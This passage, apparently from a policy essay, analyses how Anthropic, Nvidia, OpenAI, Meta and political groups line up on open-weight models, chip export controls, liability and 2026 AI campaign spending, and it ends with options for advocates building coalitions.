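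Anthropic can defend itself, which reduces its need for a law. In October it restricted what users could extract from its models' reasoning, banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some malicious requests. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Zhou, these measures cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. Anthropic conceded that the measures cost it some revenue and could inconvenience legitimate users. It also asked other providers to adopt similar defences, since copiers could otherwise move to a less protected model. David Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to intervene.

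The defences seem to have had some effect in China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November but was behind schedule, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The evidence comes from unnamed sources, and Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. Still, a company that slows its open competitors with such safeguards has achieved, without a coalition, the result its critics feared it would achieve through regulation.

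Critics also say Anthropic is poorly placed to make this accusation because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. Their complaint about inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show whether the Chinese companies broke their agreements.

### Chip export controls

Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chip exports even more directly than about open weights. Huang called American export controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. The same month, an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed Anthropic's account of chip smuggling as "tall tales". In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive called the supply of American chips to Chinese data centers the real risk to America's lead.

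Nvidia opposes chip export controls and Anthropic supports them, as their incomes predict. Without the controls, Nvidia would sell more chips and Anthropic would face stronger Chinese rivals. The two companies still disagree even though Nvidia owns part of Anthropic and sells it chips.

Each company also has a serious argument. Amodei thinks China can't build stronger models than the United States without American chips, so he sees export controls as the most direct way to keep an authoritarian government from taking the lead. Huang's argument implies that controls may work for a few years and then leave China with a chip industry that Washington cannot influence.

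The Commerce Department both loosened and tightened its chip export rules within the year. In January it eased licensing for sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). On November 16 it tightened the rules for data centers abroad, where Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips that they could not import. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes much closer scrutiny of sales to these data centers. Those that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries will also face more licensing.

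The new rule may limit open weights more than any measure aimed at them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to the sources cited in The Business Times. Nvidia would then sell fewer chips and have fewer free models for its other customers to run, and Anthropic would benefit from both changes.

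People who care about safety have reasons both to support and to oppose the chip controls. Slower Chinese progress would give everyone more time to find out what capable open models can do. But Amodei's plan for global testing requires China's cooperation, which its government may be less willing to give after losing access to chips.

The controls also bring Anthropic allies who disagree with it on other issues. Amodei's 2025 statement praised Senator Tom Cotton's position on chip sales. In a July 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Cotton's office treated the spread of Chinese open models among American companies as a threat in itself. Two days earlier, Amodei had written that American businesses' use of these models was irrelevant to his main concern.

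### Liability for modified copies

OpenAI and Google joined Meta in opposing California's SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for modified copies of their models, even though closed developers would gain most from such a rule.

The safety argument for this kind of liability is that a developer knows somebody will remove the safeguards. The House committees put the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars in computing. A developer who might have to pay for the damage would have more reason to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The main argument against it is that the developer has no control over a downloaded copy and may not be able to buy insurance against everything a stranger does with it. A court could reduce this problem by asking only whether the developer had tested for modifications it could foresee.

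The other option is to make American hosts of Chinese models liable. The Decoder lists this among the options officials have explored since 2025. Cloud providers would then become the main opponents, because they would carry the risk for models that other companies had made. They might accept liability for a few Chinese models but fight it for open models in general.

### Campaign money in 2026

Election spending shows which alliances AI firms and their executives are willing to fund. Much of it went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise unlimited sums but cannot give money directly to candidates.

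| Network | Main known backers | Sums | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, other investors, Perplexity | More than $75 million raised by June 2026 | Lighter regulation |
| Public First | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic | AI safety rules |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million ready for state races, plus a $10 million California committee with Google | State candidates who favour AI |

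NOTUS lists the donors to Leading the Future and reports that the group and its affiliates said they raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The lower figure in the table comes from WYSU (2026) and may leave out some of the affiliates. Anthropic gave its money to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three super PACs: one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both (Axios, *The AI influence network's power players*, 2026). The figures for Meta come from the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

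These alliances do not match the sides in the dispute over open weights. Andreessen Horowitz invests in open-weight developers and Brockman helps run OpenAI, which sells closed models, but both funded the same committee because they want lighter regulation. Anthropic makes money the same way OpenAI does, but it funded the opposing side. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation does not prove that OpenAI shares the committee's aims.

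Leading the Future and Public First together put $50.7 million into primary races, by The Intercept's analysis of campaign filings, which Bot Mutiny summarizes in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, on Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress in New York. Public First supported him, Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost.

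Both networks otherwise did well in the primaries. CNBC counted 25 winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, and two others had yet to face their elections. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost. But both groups may have chosen candidates who were likely to win anyway.

Leading the Future entered the second half of the year with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It then held much of that back, spending only $7.4 million on the general election by October 26. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash from voters of both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November. Public First called the losses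 "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had an obvious interest in that reading, and candidates lose for many reasons besides AI.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought would harm start-ups. According to Axios, he and others repeated the accusation in July 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were warning officials about open models.

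A week after Sacks's post, Amodei answered the charge in his 2025 statement without naming Sacks. He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He also wrote that damaging start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He cited Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control as further evidence that it did not put money first.

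The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups. Companies that want protection from newcomers usually prefer stricter rules for them, as in Yandle's examples of rules that are strictest for new plants. The argument about customers is weaker, because the start-ups that buy Claude are not the ones that publish rivals to it. Neither point applies to competitors above the threshold, such as Meta. Anthropic's refusal to sell in China cost it revenue but also made its models harder for Chinese rivals to copy.

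Sacks's charge of capture would also be more useful if his allies applied it to themselves. An adviser who listens mainly to Nvidia and to investors in open models could just as easily end up serving their interests. Anyone can check for either kind of capture by reading the rule and asking which firms would have to change what they do.

### Employees who crossed company lines

Employees of rival companies formed a different kind of coalition when they signed the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which the companies themselves did not sign. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

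Some of the AI company employees who signed the petition wanted quite different policies from those their colleagues were paying to promote. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, while Brockman, the company's president, had helped fund the campaign for lighter regulation. Meta employees signed while Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state candidates. Coalition builders can therefore find allies inside a company whose lobbyists oppose them, and those allies may know more about the risks than anyone outside.

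The signatories had commercial interests. Many AI employees own shares in their company, and a coordinated slowdown might help the leading firms stay ahead. But it could also reduce the value of those shares, and workers at competing firms would not all gain from it. The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, which made the petition easier to sign than a demand for a pause. They might not agree on a proposal that set a date or a limit.

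### Choices for coalition builders

A coalition could ask for rules based on what a model can do in tests, whether or not its weights are public. Closed developers that supported such a rule would find it hard to use simply as protection from open competitors, because it would bind them too. But developers and officials would still have to decide which version of each model to test. Testing every model with its safeguards on would make open models look safer than they are, while testing every model without them would make closed models look more dangerous than they usually are in practice. Testing each model in the form outsiders could actually use seems fairest, though it would lead to stricter results for many open models.

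Exempting small developers would weaken the accusation of regulatory capture and protect competition. For example, a hypothetical $5 million evaluation would take 1% of yearly revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 10% from one that earns $50 million. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a small company can publish a very capable model, especially if it has distilled a larger one. Amodei's later proposal to exempt *less capable* models matches the risk more closely. A government could combine the two approaches by testing every model above a capability threshold and paying for small developers' tests.

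Groups can disclose their funding more easily than their motives, but Public First Action and Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, do not have to name their donors. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Opponents can easily attack a safety organization for taking money from Anthropic, and the attack would be worse if they discovered that the organization had hidden the money. But disclosure may also lead critics to dismiss a sound argument because of who paid for it. A group could limit the damage by publishing its position on a bill before taking money from any firm with a stake in the bill.

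Commercial allies may also leave. Meta stopped publishing its main model and started again within a few months, and a closed developer that falls behind may start to support open weights. A change of leadership can also matter. Huang, the public face of the campaign for open models, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, according to Tang. Nvidia's income has not changed, so under the theory, his successor should also defend open models, though perhaps less vocally.

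Advocates could build a separate coalition for each bill, working with Anthropic on independent testing and with Nvidia against a broad ban, without endorsing either company's other aims. But building a new coalition each time is slow, and firms may be less generous to a partner who will oppose them on another bill. A lasting alliance takes less work to maintain, though its advocates may end up defending the firm's preferred details, as the environmental groups did with scrubbers.

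Advocates can also ask a firm to endorse specific legal text while its interests still match theirs, since a company finds it harder to abandon a published position on a clause than a general statement of support. Once the rule is law, a change in the firm's interests matters less, although Yandle warned that firms which profit from a rule will also resist removing it. Lawmakers can guard against that by making the rule expire on a set date unless they renew it, but a firm that had changed sides could then end a good rule by delaying the vote.
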